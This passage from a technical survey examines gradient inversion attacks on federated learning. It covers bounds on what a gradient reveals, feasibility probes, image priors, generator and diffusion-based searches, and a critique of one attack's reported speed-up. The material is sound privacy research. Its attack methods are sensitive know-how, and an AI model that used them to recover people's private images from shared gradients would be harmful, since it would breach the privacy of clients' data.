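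Excluding redundant equations can change the index's prediction. A first layer with eleven 3 × 3 kernels and a stride of 2 has 297 weights and produces 2,816 outputs from a 32 × 32 colour image. That gives 3,113 equations for the image's 3,072 values, so the index is −41, which suggests full recovery. But the redundancy in the four-pixel example arises for every ordered pair of kernels, including a kernel paired with itself. This makes 121 equations redundant and leaves at most 2,992 independent ones, 80 too few to determine the image.

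In Zhu and Blaschko's tests on CIFAR-10, the index separated networks that leaked the image from networks that did not:

| Index | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| −484 | 0.0000000042 |
| −208 | 0.00027 |
| 316 | 0.013 |
| 405 | 0.056 |
| 405 | 0.063 |

The evidence comes from only five small networks, and the index does not predict success on deep ones. A ResNet-101 had an index of about −14,000, yet Geiping and colleagues' attack on it ended with a mean squared error of 0.96. Either many of the equations were redundant or the search failed. Zhu and Blaschko therefore treat the index as an upper bound on the privacy risk.

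Their analysis also gives little weight to the gradient equations of convolutional layers. Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues (2025) object in *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* that deeper layers provide many of these equations, because their feature maps are small and they have many kernels. The attacker can also solve for each input channel separately. An 8 × 8 channel has 64 unknown values, and each 3 × 3 kernel supplies nine equations for it, so eight kernels can be enough. Having enough gradient equations matters for ReLU networks, because an output of zero hides the value before the activation and so removes an equation relating the layer's input to its output.

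### When a gradient provably identifies a batch

Wang, Lee and Lei prove that a nonlinear activation can remove the ambiguity of their linear example. In a two-layer network with hidden weights $w_j$, the gradient of the $j$-th output weight is, up to a constant,

$$g_j = \sum_i r_i\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x_i).$$

Each hidden unit measures the same batch along a different random direction. A suitably weighted average of the measurements estimates a three-dimensional array, $\sum_i c_i\, x_i \otimes x_i \otimes x_i$, whose entries are weighted sums of products of three pixels. If the images are linearly independent, the array has a unique decomposition, which determines each image. A similar matrix of products of two pixels would determine only the subspace that the images span. For ReLU, the proof uses products of four pixels.

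The method's error shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/m}$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values per image and $m$ the number of hidden units. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many units. The theorem also limits the batch size to roughly $d^{1/4}$. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this is about 7 images at 32 × 32 and 20 at 224 × 224.

From this result, Wang, Lee and Lei infer that earlier attacks more likely failed because of the optimiser than because the gradient lacked information. They suggest that image priors may help mainly by making the search easier. But the theorem covers fully connected networks with random weights, and the experiments in the main text use pairs of synthetic inputs and a network with 5,000 hidden units. Most reported failures involve convolutional networks, and the four-pixel example shows that a shared kernel can lose information even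 when a simple count looks sufficient.

Even a unique answer may be hard to find. Wang, Lee and Lei note that matching a gradient is NP-complete even for a single image, so no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently. This is a worst-case result, and particular networks can be much easier. For example, *SPEAR++* (2025) describes exact recovery of whole batches for fully connected ReLU layers. The layer's weight gradient is the product of a matrix of derivatives and a matrix of inputs, and infinitely many other pairs have the same product. The attack can find the true pair because ReLU sets about half the derivatives to zero.

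### The optimal attacker

Missing information has a precise definition: it is the error that remains when the attacker has unlimited computing power. *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage* describes this optimal attacker. Suppose an attack succeeds if its reconstruction $x_0$ lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of the true image. Given a gradient $g$, the attacker should choose

$$\hat{x}(g) = \arg\max_{x_0} \int_{\lVert x - x_0 \rVert \le \epsilon} p(g \mid x)\, p(x)\, dx,$$

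where $p(x)$ is the probability of an image before the attacker receives the gradient, and $p(g \mid x)$ is the probability that a client with image $x$ sends $g$. If clients send exact gradients, the second factor rules out every image with a different gradient. Suppose two very different images remain and one is nine times as probable as the other. The optimal attacker picks the more probable one and is wrong 10% of the time. If a real attack is wrong more often, the excess comes from its search, its objective or its assumptions about images.

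Nobody can compute this attacker exactly for photographs, because the distribution of natural images is unknown and the integral is intractable. Balunović and colleagues approximate it with total variation as the image prior and Adam as the solver. On CIFAR-10 gradients with Gaussian noise, after 500 training steps, their approximation did worse than matching by Euclidean distance (17.9 dB against 18.6 dB). The two objectives are equivalent in this case, so the difference probably comes from the settings that tuning happened to produce.

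When clients zeroed half of the gradient entries and then added Gaussian noise, the approximation scored 20.7 dB on an untrained network, 2 dB more than the cosine distance and 4 dB more than the Euclidean distance. Every attack received gradients altered in the same way, so the older attacks lost at least this much because of their objectives rather than missing information. The approximation's one advantage was an exact model of how the clients altered their gradients.

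Running an attack can only give an upper bound on the optimal attacker's error, so a lower bound has to come from a proof. *Optimal Defenses Against Gradient Reconstruction Attacks* (2024) derives a lower bound for any reconstruction algorithm from the Bayesian Cramér–Rao inequality, which relates the error to how sensitively the observed data depend on the unknown. *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses* (2024) separates a lower bound for two-layer networks with random weights from the error that a specific algorithm reaches. The Cramér–Rao bound approaches zero as the noise that the client adds disappears, so it cannot explain why attacks fail on exact gradients.

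### The feasibility probe

Valadi and colleagues developed a less compute-intensive test for deep networks, called the target-interpolation feasibility probe. It needs the true image, so it is a tool for researchers rather than attackers.

1. Draw an image of random noise, $x_0$, and take the straight path from it to the true image $x^*$, given by $x(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)x_0 + \alpha x^*$.
2. At regular points along the path, measure how much a short step towards the true image reduces the gradient mismatch.
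3. Measure the same for ten random steps of equal length. Their directions are smooth patterns, made by enlarging coarse noise to the size of the image.
4. Mark the point if at least one random step reduces the mismatch more than the step towards the true image does.
5. Repeat this for ten noise images and average the share of marked points over the first 90% of the path. The result is the non-specificity rate.

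The mismatch could fall along the path simply because the noise fades, so the comparison with random steps is necessary. The random patterns are smooth because pixel-level noise would almost never be a useful direction, making it too easy to beat. The probe takes about 4,000 forward and backward passes, while one attack takes around 10,000 iterations, each requiring more computation than a pass.

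A rate of 0 means that no random step ever beat the step towards the true image. If the true direction were no better than a random one, it would come first among the eleven steps about one time in eleven, so the rate would be about 0.91.

Valadi and colleagues applied the probe to three object detectors and to five classifiers adapted to CIFAR-10:

| Network | Client's mode | Non-specificity rate | Full attack from noise |
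|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-nano | training | 0.97 | failed |
| DETR | training or inference | 0.91 | failed |
| RetinaNet | training | 0.88 | failed |
| RetinaNet | inference | 0.68 | failed |
| YOLOv8-nano | inference | 0.00 | recovered faint structure |
| MaxViT-T | training | 0.76 | failed |
| ViT-B/16 | training | 0.09 | failed |
| SwinV2-T | training | 0.05 | succeeded |
| ConvNeXt-T | training | 0.01 | failed |
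| Swin-T | training | 0.00 | succeeded |

For the detectors in training mode, stepping towards the true image worked about as well as stepping in a random direction, and it increased the mismatch at 36 to 52% of the points. RetinaNet in inference mode was an intermediate case, because the true direction stood out from random ones only over roughly the last 30% of the path. An attacker who starts with a good enough image might therefore succeed where one starting from noise fails.

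The full attack failed on every network with a high rate, but a low rate did not guarantee success. The attack recovered images from SwinV2-T but not from ConvNeXt-T, which had a lower rate. Valadi and colleagues therefore regard a low rate as necessary but not sufficient for the attack to succeed.

A smooth fall in gradient mismatch along a straight path to the true image does not show that a solver can recover the image. Near the true image, the squared gradient distance is about $\lVert Jd \rVert^2$, where $d$ is the remaining image error and $J$ is the Jacobian of the gradient with respect to the image. Halving $d$ along the straight path cuts this distance to a quarter, whatever the singular values of $J$. The mismatch therefore falls just as smoothly if some patterns would take millions of steps to recover, or if the gradient does not determine them at all. A solver is also not given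 this path, and can leave it within a few steps.

Unlike the random steps, a step towards the true image also removes noise, so a low rate could partly reflect a general preference for less noisy images. Stepping towards a different photograph instead would test this, and Valadi and colleagues suggest such decoys for future work.

### Starting from a corrupted copy

In a second experiment, Valadi and colleagues ran the full attack from various points on the path from the true CIFAR-10 image to pure noise, with blends of the two in between. No real attacker would have the true image to start from, so the experiment gives an upper limit on how much a good guess could help.

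With Swin-T and SwinV2-T, the attack reconstructed images accurately from every starting image. With ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T and ConvNeXt-T, the results got steadily worse as the share of noise in the starting image increased. On MaxViT-T, for example, LPIPS rose from 0.014 to 0.131. The attack still improved on its noisy starting images, but Valadi and colleagues attribute much of this improvement to total variation, which smooths away noise even when the gradient contributes nothing.

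They infer two kinds of failure from the experiments. For MaxViT-T and the resistant detectors, the objective gives no direction towards the true image. For ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T it does, but they suspect that many different images match the gradient about equally well. They describe both as a lack of information in the gradient and tentatively conclude that missing information limits attacks more than optimisation does.

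Neither inference follows from the experiments. An objective can be flat, giving the search no direction, even if the gradient determines the image. In the one-pixel ReLU example, a search starting below 0.5 had no direction to follow, although simple division would have recovered the pixel.

The evidence that many images match the gradient is also indirect. Local minima, or a search that makes little progress in slow directions, would also make the result depend on the starting image. The final gradient mismatch would help distinguish these explanations. If the runs ended at wrong images with almost no mismatch, the gradient would be ambiguous, whereas a clear remaining mismatch would suggest that the search had failed. Valadi and colleagues report image quality for these runs but not the final mismatch. Moreover, for ViT-B/16, the gradients of the position embeddings can determine the image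 exactly.

### Evidence from better objectives

The strongest argument for missing information is that the failures were so consistent. They persisted across many starting images and an automated search for good settings, whereas successful attacks showed recognisable structure early on, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. But all the runs matched gradients by cosine distance with signed steps and total variation, and this shared method could have caused every failure. L-BFGS would also have failed consistently on many ReLU networks from which Adam later recovered images.

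A more direct test is to change the objective and leave the gradient as it is. Any improvement then shows that the old attack had not used all the available information. The subspace constraints of Bouros and Liavas are well suited to this test, because the attacker calculates them from the client's gradient and uses no outside data. These are the LPIPS scores on CIFAR-10 for a three-layer fully connected network with Leaky ReLU:

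| Batch size | Cosine matching | With a soft affine constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.153 | 0.087 |
| 32 | 0.252 | 0.087 |
| 64 | 0.481 | 0.139 |
| 128 | 0.574 | 0.481 |
| 256 | 0.599 | 0.581 |

At a batch size of 64, plain matching recovered very little, although the gradient contained enough information for much better images. At 256, the constraint hardly helped, so either a failed search or missing information could explain the result. The comparison may somewhat overstate the constraint's benefit, since Bouros and Liavas ran the older attack with its published settings.

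There is similar evidence for convolutional networks. The coarse-to-fine attack of Zhu, Yang and colleagues recovered single CIFAR-10 images from ResNet-18 gradients far more accurately than older attacks did, though it took longer to run. An experimenter who had tried only the older attacks might have concluded that the gradients lacked the detail those attacks failed to recover.

These results do not show that the networks of Valadi and colleagues leak their images. Nobody has reported a better objective that recovers the images from MaxViT-T or from detectors in training mode, and BatchNorm in training mode can remove brightness and contrast from the gradient. The probe cannot settle the question for full-size networks either. At 224 × 224 pixels, its rate was zero for every model, including those that resisted, because the random steps were too weak to compete. The conclusion about modern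 ImageNet networks therefore rests on failed attacks against a single image, which show only that one well-tuned method without a learned image prior recovered little.

Wang, Lee and Lei's claim that reconstructions usually fail because of the search is equally hard to generalise. It is well supported for wide fully connected networks. For convolutional networks, the cause of failure depends on the kernels, strides and normalisation, and for many of the deep ones there is neither a proof that only one image matches the gradient nor a known second image that does.

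### What a low matching error certifies

If the attack uses the exact gradient and the correct labels and normalisation, a gradient mismatch clearly above zero proves that the search has not found the true image. When the mismatch is low, the reconstruction is consistent with the gradient but may still not be the true image.

How tightly the gradient distance constrains the pixels depends on the singular values of the Jacobian. Close to the true image, a gradient distance of $\varepsilon$ limits the error in a pattern with singular value $s$ to about $\varepsilon/s$. With a distance of 0.001, the error is at most 0.0001 in a pattern with singular value 10, but can be as large as 1 in a pattern with singular value 0.001. Farther away there is no such limit, since a completely different image may have the same gradient.

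With a batch, the wrong images can also match the gradient, because only the average of their gradients has to be right. If two images have gradients of (1, 0) and (0, 1), two copies of an image with the gradient (0.5, 0.5) match the average exactly. *MAGIA* (2025) calls this a "spurious solution" and tries to avoid it by also computing the gradient loss on random subsets of the reconstructed batch.

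Badiya and colleagues often found that runs from different starting images ended in distinct local optima. In that case, the gradient mismatch helps the attacker choose between the runs only if it is clearly lower for one than for the others.

A researcher who has the true image can also evaluate the attack's full objective on it, including any image prior. If the true image scores better than the reconstruction, the search has failed, and a better solver might help. If the reconstruction scores better, the problem is in the objective, and further searching would not correct it. To show that information is missing, the researcher has to prove that the equations don't determine the image uniquely or find a second image with the same gradient, as Zhu and Blaschko did with their twin data.

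An attacker can't make this comparison and has to judge candidates by how plausible they look. Zhu and Blaschko automated this judgement for two candidates, one from DLG and one from their closed-form method. They smoothed each image with a 3 × 3 average and kept the one that changed less, because poor reconstructions tend to be noisy. On a six-layer convolutional network and CIFAR-10, this gave a mean squared error of 0.0069, against 0.010 for the closed-form method alone and 0.050 for DLG.

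## Image priors and smaller search spaces

An attacker can use an image prior to favour plausible images during the search, either by adding a penalty to the objective or by limiting the images that the search can reach. The prior can make the search faster and the result more natural, but part of the reconstructed image then comes from the prior rather than the client's gradient.

### How a prior trades accuracy for speed

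Take again an image with a coarse pattern and a fine one, whose singular values are 10 and 1. Let $a$ and $b$ be the amounts of the two patterns in the dummy image, and $a^*$ and $b^*$ the true amounts. The attacker adds a penalty that pulls the fine pattern towards a typical amount $b_0$:

$$100(a-a^*)^2 + (b-b^*)^2 + 9(b-b_0)^2 .$$

Without the penalty, the condition number is 100, and gradient descent needs about 230 steps to cut the error a hundredfold. The penalty raises the curvature of the fine pattern from 2 to 20, so the condition number falls to 10 and about 23 steps are enough. But the search now ends at

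$$b = 0.1\,b^* + 0.9\,b_0 ,$$

so nine tenths of the fine detail comes from the prior. A smoothing penalty sets $b_0$ to zero and erases 90% of the fine pattern. A prior trained on millions of photographs may put $b_0$ close to the truth, and the result is then both fast and accurate, though mostly because of a good guess. A slower search without the penalty would have recovered the fine pattern exactly.

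If the gradient did not depend on the fine pattern, the search would end at $b = b_0$, and the picture could look just as sharp. The picture's sharpness therefore doesn't show how much of its detail came from the gradient.

### Total variation and BatchNorm statistics

The weakest prior in common use is total variation,

$$\mathrm{TV}(x) = \sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2}.$$

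For a single row of pixels, the total variation penalty adds up the sizes of the changes from one pixel to the next. The rows (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 0.33, 0.67, 1) both score 1, while the noisy row (0, 0.2, 0, 1) scores 1.4. The penalty therefore suppresses speckle without favouring blurred edges over sharp ones, but it also removes fine texture. The search still optimises every pixel, and the attacker needs no outside data and no extra pass through the network. The benefit varies between experiments: removing the penalty hardly changed Geiping and colleagues' results on a ResNet-18, while Liu and colleagues gained about 1.5 dB on two ImageNet pictures by adding it.

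With $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ as the reference mean and variance for layer $l$, GradInversion's BatchNorm term is

$$R_{\mathrm{BN}} = \sum_l \lVert \mu_l(x') - \mu_l \rVert + \lVert \sigma_l^2(x') - \sigma_l^2 \rVert .$$

The forward pass already produces the activations, so the term adds little computation. If the reference values are the averages stored during training, the term is a true prior, because it favours images with typical activations. If they are the exact values for the private batch, they are measurements of the client's data. A ResNet-18 has 4,800 BatchNorm channels and so supplies 9,600 such numbers, more than three times the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR image. Valadi and colleagues say that exact statistics substantially reduce the ambiguity of the problem. GradInversion's results were 1.7 dB worse with stored averages, which is consistent with this. Any gain from using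 the exact values should be attributed to the extra information rather than to a better search.

### Searching for a smaller picture

Neighbouring pixels in natural images often have similar colours, so an attacker can search for a small version of an image and enlarge it. The ROG attack in *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2022) does this for batches of sixteen 128 × 128 images with known labels. It shrinks each random starting image by a factor of four in each direction, which reduces the number of values to optimise from 49,152 to 3,072 per image. At every iteration, it enlarges the small image by bicubic interpolation, feeds the result through the client's network and compares the gradients.

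Enlarging the small picture $z$ to the full-size picture $x$ is a linear operation, $x = Uz$, so the derivative with respect to $z$ is $U^\top$ times the derivative with respect to $x$. Each pixel's derivative in the small picture is therefore a weighted sum of derivatives from a neighbourhood of pixels in the enlarged one, and pixel-level noise tends to cancel. Each iteration still takes almost as much computation, because the enlarged picture has to pass through the whole network.

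The search produces a blurred picture, which a separate network then sharpens. Yue and colleagues trained this network on ImageNet photographs that they had degraded artificially. They report that the search and the network together reduced the number of iterations from about 10,000 to 100 and LPIPS from 0.7 to 0.2. The improvement in LPIPS is large, since a random picture of the right class scores about 0.63.

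The ablation separates the effect of the smaller search space from that of sharpening fairly well. After 100 iterations in the smaller space, without sharpening, the images were distorted and blurry but showed some structure. After 20,000 iterations over all the pixels, followed by sharpening, the images were unrecognisable. The smaller space therefore helped recover coarse content that the search over all the pixels did not recover, and the sharpening network added finer detail.

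Yue and colleagues also trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and expand it again, with codes of 8,192, 2,048 and 512 numbers. Searching over any of these codes converged faster than searching over pixels, but searches over the two shorter codes converged more slowly than the search over the longest. A shorter code has fewer unknowns but loses more of the image, which may prevent the gradients from matching.

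The main experiments used LeNet, a shallow network, although Yue and colleagues report consistent results for VGG-7 and ResNet-18 without BatchNorm layers. The 100-iteration figure also excludes training the sharpening network.

### Searching the inputs of a generator

A generator is a network that turns a short list of random numbers, the latent code $z$, into a realistic picture $G(z)$. With a trained generator, the attacker can search over the code alone:

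$$z^* = \arg\min_z\; d\bigl(g(G(z)),\, g^*\bigr) + \lambda R(z),$$

where $d$ is the distance between gradients and $R$ penalises codes unlike those used in training. Badiya and colleagues give this form for attacks on fine-tuned vision transformers with known labels. It rules out most noise from the start, but it also rules out the client's image unless the generator can produce it.

GGL, the attack of Li and colleagues, uses a generator trained on 162,000 face photographs for its face experiments and BigGAN, pretrained on ImageNet, for the rest. Restricting the search to images the generator can produce led to errors. One reconstruction showed the object facing another way, and another showed the right breed of dog but left out the person beside it, because people are rare in that class of photographs. When Guo and colleagues used the ImageNet generator to attack CIFAR-100 images, the reconstructions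 did not even show the right subjects.

The attacker can relax the restriction by adjusting the generator's weights after finding a good code. GIAS, an earlier attack, searches the code first and the weights second. In IGIMS, Fang, Wang and Li (2024), in *Iterative and mixed-spaces image gradient inversion attack in federated learning*, repeat the two stages in small rounds, and search the code with CMA-ES, the method that samples many candidates. They compared both attacks with Geiping and colleagues' pixel search on 30 single images per dataset and untrained networks. Each cell gives PSNR and then LPIPS:

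| Images and network | Pixel search | GIAS | IGIMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 22.9 dB, 0.013 | 24.4 dB, 0.009 | 26.3 dB, 0.007 |
| FFHQ faces, ResNet-18 | 22.0 dB, 0.017 | 23.3 dB, 0.013 | 25.0 dB, 0.007 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 14.1 dB, 0.797 | 15.9 dB, 0.551 | 16.7 dB, 0.467 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 12.6 dB, 0.881 | 13.1 dB, 0.570 | 13.7 dB, 0.527 |

On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the generator improved PSNR by only 1.1 dB but reduced LPIPS by 40%. A prior can improve a picture's texture much more than its individual pixels. For CIFAR-10 and the faces, Fang and colleagues had no pretrained generator and trained one from the shared gradients alone, so the gains on those datasets did not require outside photographs.

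The speed advantage is less clear. For ImageNet, Fang and colleagues list 300 CMA-ES updates and 1,000 Adam updates, against 20,000 iterations for the pixel search. If their stated CMA-ES budget of 50 means 50 candidates per update, the CMA-ES stage alone evaluates 15,000 images. Each evaluation skips the second backward pass but adds a pass through BigGAN. Fang and colleagues show that their objective falls faster than GIAS's but do not give the time per image. *GUIDE* (2025) notes that searching a generator's codes can speed up and stabilise an attack but often requires extra tuning for each image, which adds to the total computation.

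### Untrained generators

The design of a convolutional network makes regular structure easier to produce than noise, even when the weights are random. An attacker can use this as an image prior without any training data by keeping the input code of an untrained generator fixed and adjusting its weights until the gradients match. This does not necessarily reduce the number of unknowns, since a generator can have more weights than the image has pixels.

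CI-Net works this way. Guo and colleagues ran it for 2,000 iterations. It recovered the client's actual pixels from a ResNet-18 with sigmoid units but failed with ReLU, Leaky ReLU and GELU. They attribute the difference to the sigmoid being almost linear between −2 and 2, where most of the inputs lay. This explanation is doubtful, because the sigmoid's slope at 2 is only 42% of its slope at 0, and Leaky ReLU is exactly linear on each side of zero. Smoothness alone doesn't explain the result either, because GELU is also smooth.

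The dependence on sigmoids may be specific to CI-Net. Fang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18, which normally uses ReLU, and found that an untrained generator produced only slightly worse CIFAR-10 images than a trained one and beat the older attacks. Their attack adjusted both the code and the weights over several rounds, so CI-Net's fixed code or short run could explain its failures.

### Diffusion models and trained inverters

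In the usual attack with a diffusion model, the gradient guides every step from noise to image. *GUIDE* instead uses a diffusion model as a denoiser specialised for gradient inversion. Both attacks need a model pretrained on suitable images. Diffusion models have also attracted interest for attacks on gradients with added noise, where an image prior has more missing information to supply.

A stronger prior does not always give a more accurate image. *NL-SME* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared two attacks on sets of 50 images that clients had used for 100 training steps. Both match the update at a point between the client's initial and final weights, but one, adapted from the DGGI attack, also uses a diffusion model. On CIFAR-100, this version scored 21.2 dB and the other, SME, scored 21.5 dB. On handwritten characters, they scored 21.6 and 21.4 dB respectively. These differences are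 smaller than the variation between runs. The images were small and the networks untrained, so diffusion may help more in other settings.

Trained inverters require most of their computation before the attack. The attacker computes gradients for a large auxiliary set of other images and trains a network to turn a gradient back into its image. Reconstructing a client's image then takes one pass through that network. Guo and colleagues tested one such method, *Learning to Invert*, training the inverter for 5,000 epochs, or passes through the auxiliary set. It recovered pixels rather than just the subject, but its accuracy fell with larger batches, higher resolutions and more complex networks. How far the client's network had been trained made little difference.

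The auxiliary images used to train an inverter have to resemble the client's, which an attacker may be unable to ensure. The map from image to gradient also changes whenever the model's weights change, so an inverter trained for one round of federated learning may not work in the next. According to *Gradient Inversion Transcript*, an inverter's output loses fine detail, but an optimisation search that starts from that output preserves more detail.

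### Plausible pictures from random noise

To test how much a generator's output depends on the gradient, Guo and colleagues gave GGL the correct label but replaced the client's gradient with random Gaussian noise. The attack still produced convincing ImageNet pictures of the right kind of object, because the generator produced a typical member of the class specified by the label.

A realistic picture of the right subject is therefore not evidence that an attack has recovered the client's image. Guo and colleagues go further and conclude that the gradient matters less to GGL than the label and the generator, but they judged the results by eye. A stricter test would measure whether pictures made with the real gradient are closer to the client's image than pictures made with noise or with the gradient of another image from the same class.

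Some evidence suggests that the gradient contributes information beyond the label. Li and colleagues found that reconstructed faces often matched the original in hair colour, head posture and background colour, although the label gave only the person's gender. The ImageNet results are less convincing. GGL's reconstructions averaged a PSNR of 5.7 dB and an LPIPS of 0.574, whereas Yue and colleagues obtained 7.7 dB and 0.631 when they compared generated images with randomly chosen images of the same class. GGL was therefore worse than this chance level in PSNR and only slightly better in LPIPS, though the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different images.

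Yue and colleagues also measured the effect of replacing recovered pictures with more realistic generated ones. They searched BigGAN for pictures similar to ROG's reconstructions, without using the gradient again. An image classifier then tagged each picture's contents, such as its objects, colours and season. The last column gives the number of tags shared with the original divided by the number of tags found in either picture.

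| Original | Version | PSNR | SSIM | Tag overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | ROG | 22.1 dB | 0.897 | 0.40 |
| Dog | BigGAN lookalike | 14.9 dB | 0.611 | 0.63 |
| Robin | ROG | 20.8 dB | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Robin | BigGAN lookalike | 15.3 dB | 0.285 | 0.60 |

The lookalikes reproduced the original images less accurately but showed their subjects more clearly. For the robin, the squared error rose by a factor of about 3.5, while the tag overlap more than doubled. This can help an attacker who wants to know the species of a bird or the season, but when Yue and colleagues tried it on human faces, the results did not reveal who the people were.

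### AFGI's claimed speed-up

AFGI stands for "accurate and fast-convergent gradient inversion". Liu and colleagues report that it takes over 85% less time than Geiping and colleagues' attack and gives better images. It optimises the pixels directly, with the labels from its own recovery step, and minimises

$$1 - \cos(g, g^*) + 0.1\,R_{\mathrm{TV}} + 0.001\,R_{\mathrm{mean}} + 0.01\,R_{\mathrm{edge}} .$$

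It starts from a uniformly grey picture. The experiments used a pretrained ResNet-50 and ImageNet pictures of 224 × 224 pixels.

#### The two new terms

The mean-colour term $R_{\mathrm{mean}}$ is the distance between the picture's average red, green and blue values and the fixed values 0.491, 0.467 and 0.421. Liu and colleagues obtained these by averaging the means of five image datasets. The term can correct an overall colour cast, but it pulls every picture towards the same average, even those that should be much lighter or darker, such as a snowfield or a black cat.

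The edge term $R_{\mathrm{edge}}$ is meant to put objects in the right place. GradInversion does this by comparing several runs, which takes more time. AFGI calculates the edge term as follows.

1. It takes the gradient just before the final layer and keeps the entries above a threshold.
2. It rescales the positions of those entries in the list to the height and width of the picture, and takes the middle one as the target point.
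3. At each iteration, it finds edges in the dummy image with the Canny edge detector, a standard image-processing method, and takes the middle edge pixel.
4. It penalises the distance between the two points.

It is hard to see how this could locate an object. A ResNet-50 averages its features over all positions before the final layer, and the gradient of a convolution kernel is also a sum over positions, so an entry's place in the list does not correspond to a place in the picture. The published procedure also calculates the row and column from the same number, so in a square picture they are equal and the target point always lies on the diagonal.

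The penalty also cannot guide an ordinary gradient-based search. The Canny detector classifies each pixel as edge or non-edge, so a tiny change in the image usually doesn't move the middle edge pixel, and the penalty's derivative is then zero. Liu and colleagues do not describe a smooth substitute.

#### The ablation

Liu and colleagues added the terms one at a time and measured the results on two pictures:

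| Objective | Picture 1: PSNR, LPIPS | Picture 2: PSNR, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching only | 14.5 dB, 0.758 | 14.9 dB, 0.704 |
| with total variation | 16.1 dB, 0.607 | 16.3 dB, 0.590 |
| with mean colour as well | 16.3 dB, 0.564 | 16.1 dB, 0.612 |
| with the edge term as well | 17.5 dB, 0.491 | 15.9 dB, 0.576 |

Total variation clearly helped both pictures. The mean-colour term improved the first picture slightly and made the second slightly worse. The edge term improved LPIPS on both but lowered PSNR on the second. With only two pictures, such small and mixed changes could be due to chance. The ablation measures only quality, so it doesn't show whether either new term makes the search faster.

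The grey start seems to matter more. The first picture scored 17.5 dB from a grey start, but 12.5 dB when Liu and colleagues started from random noise. Part of this advantage may exist before the search begins, because a plain grey picture already scores 14 dB against a photograph whose pixels differ from the grey by a root-mean-square value of 0.2. The 5 dB difference is also within the range that Geiping and colleagues saw between runs, so repeated noise starts would be a better comparison.

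#### Where the 85% comes from

The main comparison covers the same two pictures, with one image per gradient:

| Attack | PSNR, pictures 1 and 2 | LPIPS, pictures 1 and 2 | What the pictures show |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFGI | 17.5 and 15.9 dB | 0.491 and 0.576 | recognisable objects |
| Geiping and colleagues | 10.1 and 11.6 dB | 0.679 and 0.681 | distorted colours |
| ROG | 19.3 and 17.9 dB | 0.604 and 0.597 | no recognisable object |
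| DLG | 3.6 and 3.6 dB | 1.424 and 1.484 | no recognisable object |

ROG has the highest PSNR on both pictures, although its output contains no recognisable object. Liu and colleagues attribute this to smoothing, which avoids large pixel errors. AFGI was slower than ROG and DLG, and faster only than Geiping and colleagues' attack.

That attack made eight runs of 24,000 iterations, or 192,000 in all, while AFGI made one run of 10,000. Running the earlier attack once instead of eight times would save 87.5% of the time, which is enough to account for the whole reported saving. If AFGI's iterations took equally long, its shorter run should have raised the saving to about 95%, so each iteration may have taken longer, perhaps because of the edge detection.

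Liu and colleagues list an A100 GPU for AFGI. For the older attack, they quote 8.5 hours per image on a V100, an older GPU, and they do not say which GPU they used for the timing comparison. They also did not test the older attack with a single run from a grey image or with a limit of 10,000 iterations, although Geiping and colleagues had called its budget conservative.

AFGI may still need fewer restarts, which would be an advantage. It produced recognisable objects from single runs on both pictures, and Liu and colleagues show three further examples. But because it starts from a uniform grey image, an attacker whose first run fails can't retry from a new random start and would have to change something else.

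### What a fair comparison of speed needs

Two attacks are comparable only if they have the same information. Known labels, exact BatchNorm statistics or a generator trained on similar pictures can shorten a search, so an attack that has them may be faster without using a better search method. Valadi and colleagues note that modern attacks still share a gradient-matching core and differ mainly in what they assume about the attacker. Both attacks also have to run on the same hardware, with restarts counted, until they reach the same reconstruction quality.

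Suppose an attack takes a time $T$ to train its prior and then recovers $N$ images. Each run takes a time $t$ and reaches the target quality with probability $p$. If the runs are independent and the attacker can recognise success, the expected time per image is

$$\frac{T}{N} + \frac{t}{p}.$$

An attack with no training, 30-minute runs and a 90% success rate needs about 33 minutes per image. An attack with 20 hours of training, two-minute runs and a 50% success rate needs four minutes per image plus that image's share of the training time. The second attack becomes faster at about $N = 41$ images. If the attacker has to retrain for every round, only the images from that round count towards $N$.

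Few papers report all the values in this formula. Eltaras and colleagues timed their closed-form attack, R-CONV, against DLG and R-GAP on the same Intel i7 processor, and report that it was faster and more accurate than both. Using the same hardware makes the comparison fair in one respect, but an attacker would normally run DLG's search on a GPU.

Xia and colleagues compared attacks that use priors on one GPU, with the same private images and the correct labels throughout. Their times include architecture search and image generation by the diffusion model. Each attack reconstructed 50 CIFAR-100 images together and ran its final stage for 1,000 iterations. NL-SME is their own method for updates from several training steps. GI-NAS uses an untrained network and chooses its architecture separately for each batch.

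| Attack | PSNR | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues | 14.9 dB | less than NL-SME |
| FedLeak | 14.4 dB | 47.2 s |
| GI-NAS | 15.9 dB | 59.3 s |
| SME | 21.5 dB | 16.5 s |
| DGGI, with a diffusion model | 21.2 dB | more than NL-SME |
| NL-SME | 26.1 dB | 25.4 s |

The first three attacks are at a disadvantage because they treat the client's 100 training steps as a single gradient, so the effect of a prior is easier to judge within each group. GI-NAS gained 1 dB over Geiping and colleagues' attack but took more than twice as long, and adding a diffusion model to SME's approach increased the time without improving the images. The list of timed stages does not include pretraining the diffusion model, which would increase the time difference if counted.

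The same experiments show that neither iteration counts nor gradient-evaluation counts can substitute for measured time. Xia and colleagues ran two versions of their attack with 2,000 gradient evaluations each. The version that made one evaluation per iteration took 38.6 seconds and reached 25.0 dB, while the one that made two took 25.4 seconds and reached 26.1 dB. Halving the first version's iterations to 1,000, the same number as the second's, cut its time to 19.9 seconds without changing its score.

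A fixed number of iterations can also hide how early an attack gets close to its final result. NL-SME reached 26.0 dB, within 0.1 dB of its final score, after about 400 of its 1,000 iterations. If its iterations take equal time, this took about 10 seconds.

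## Noisy gradients and updates from several training steps

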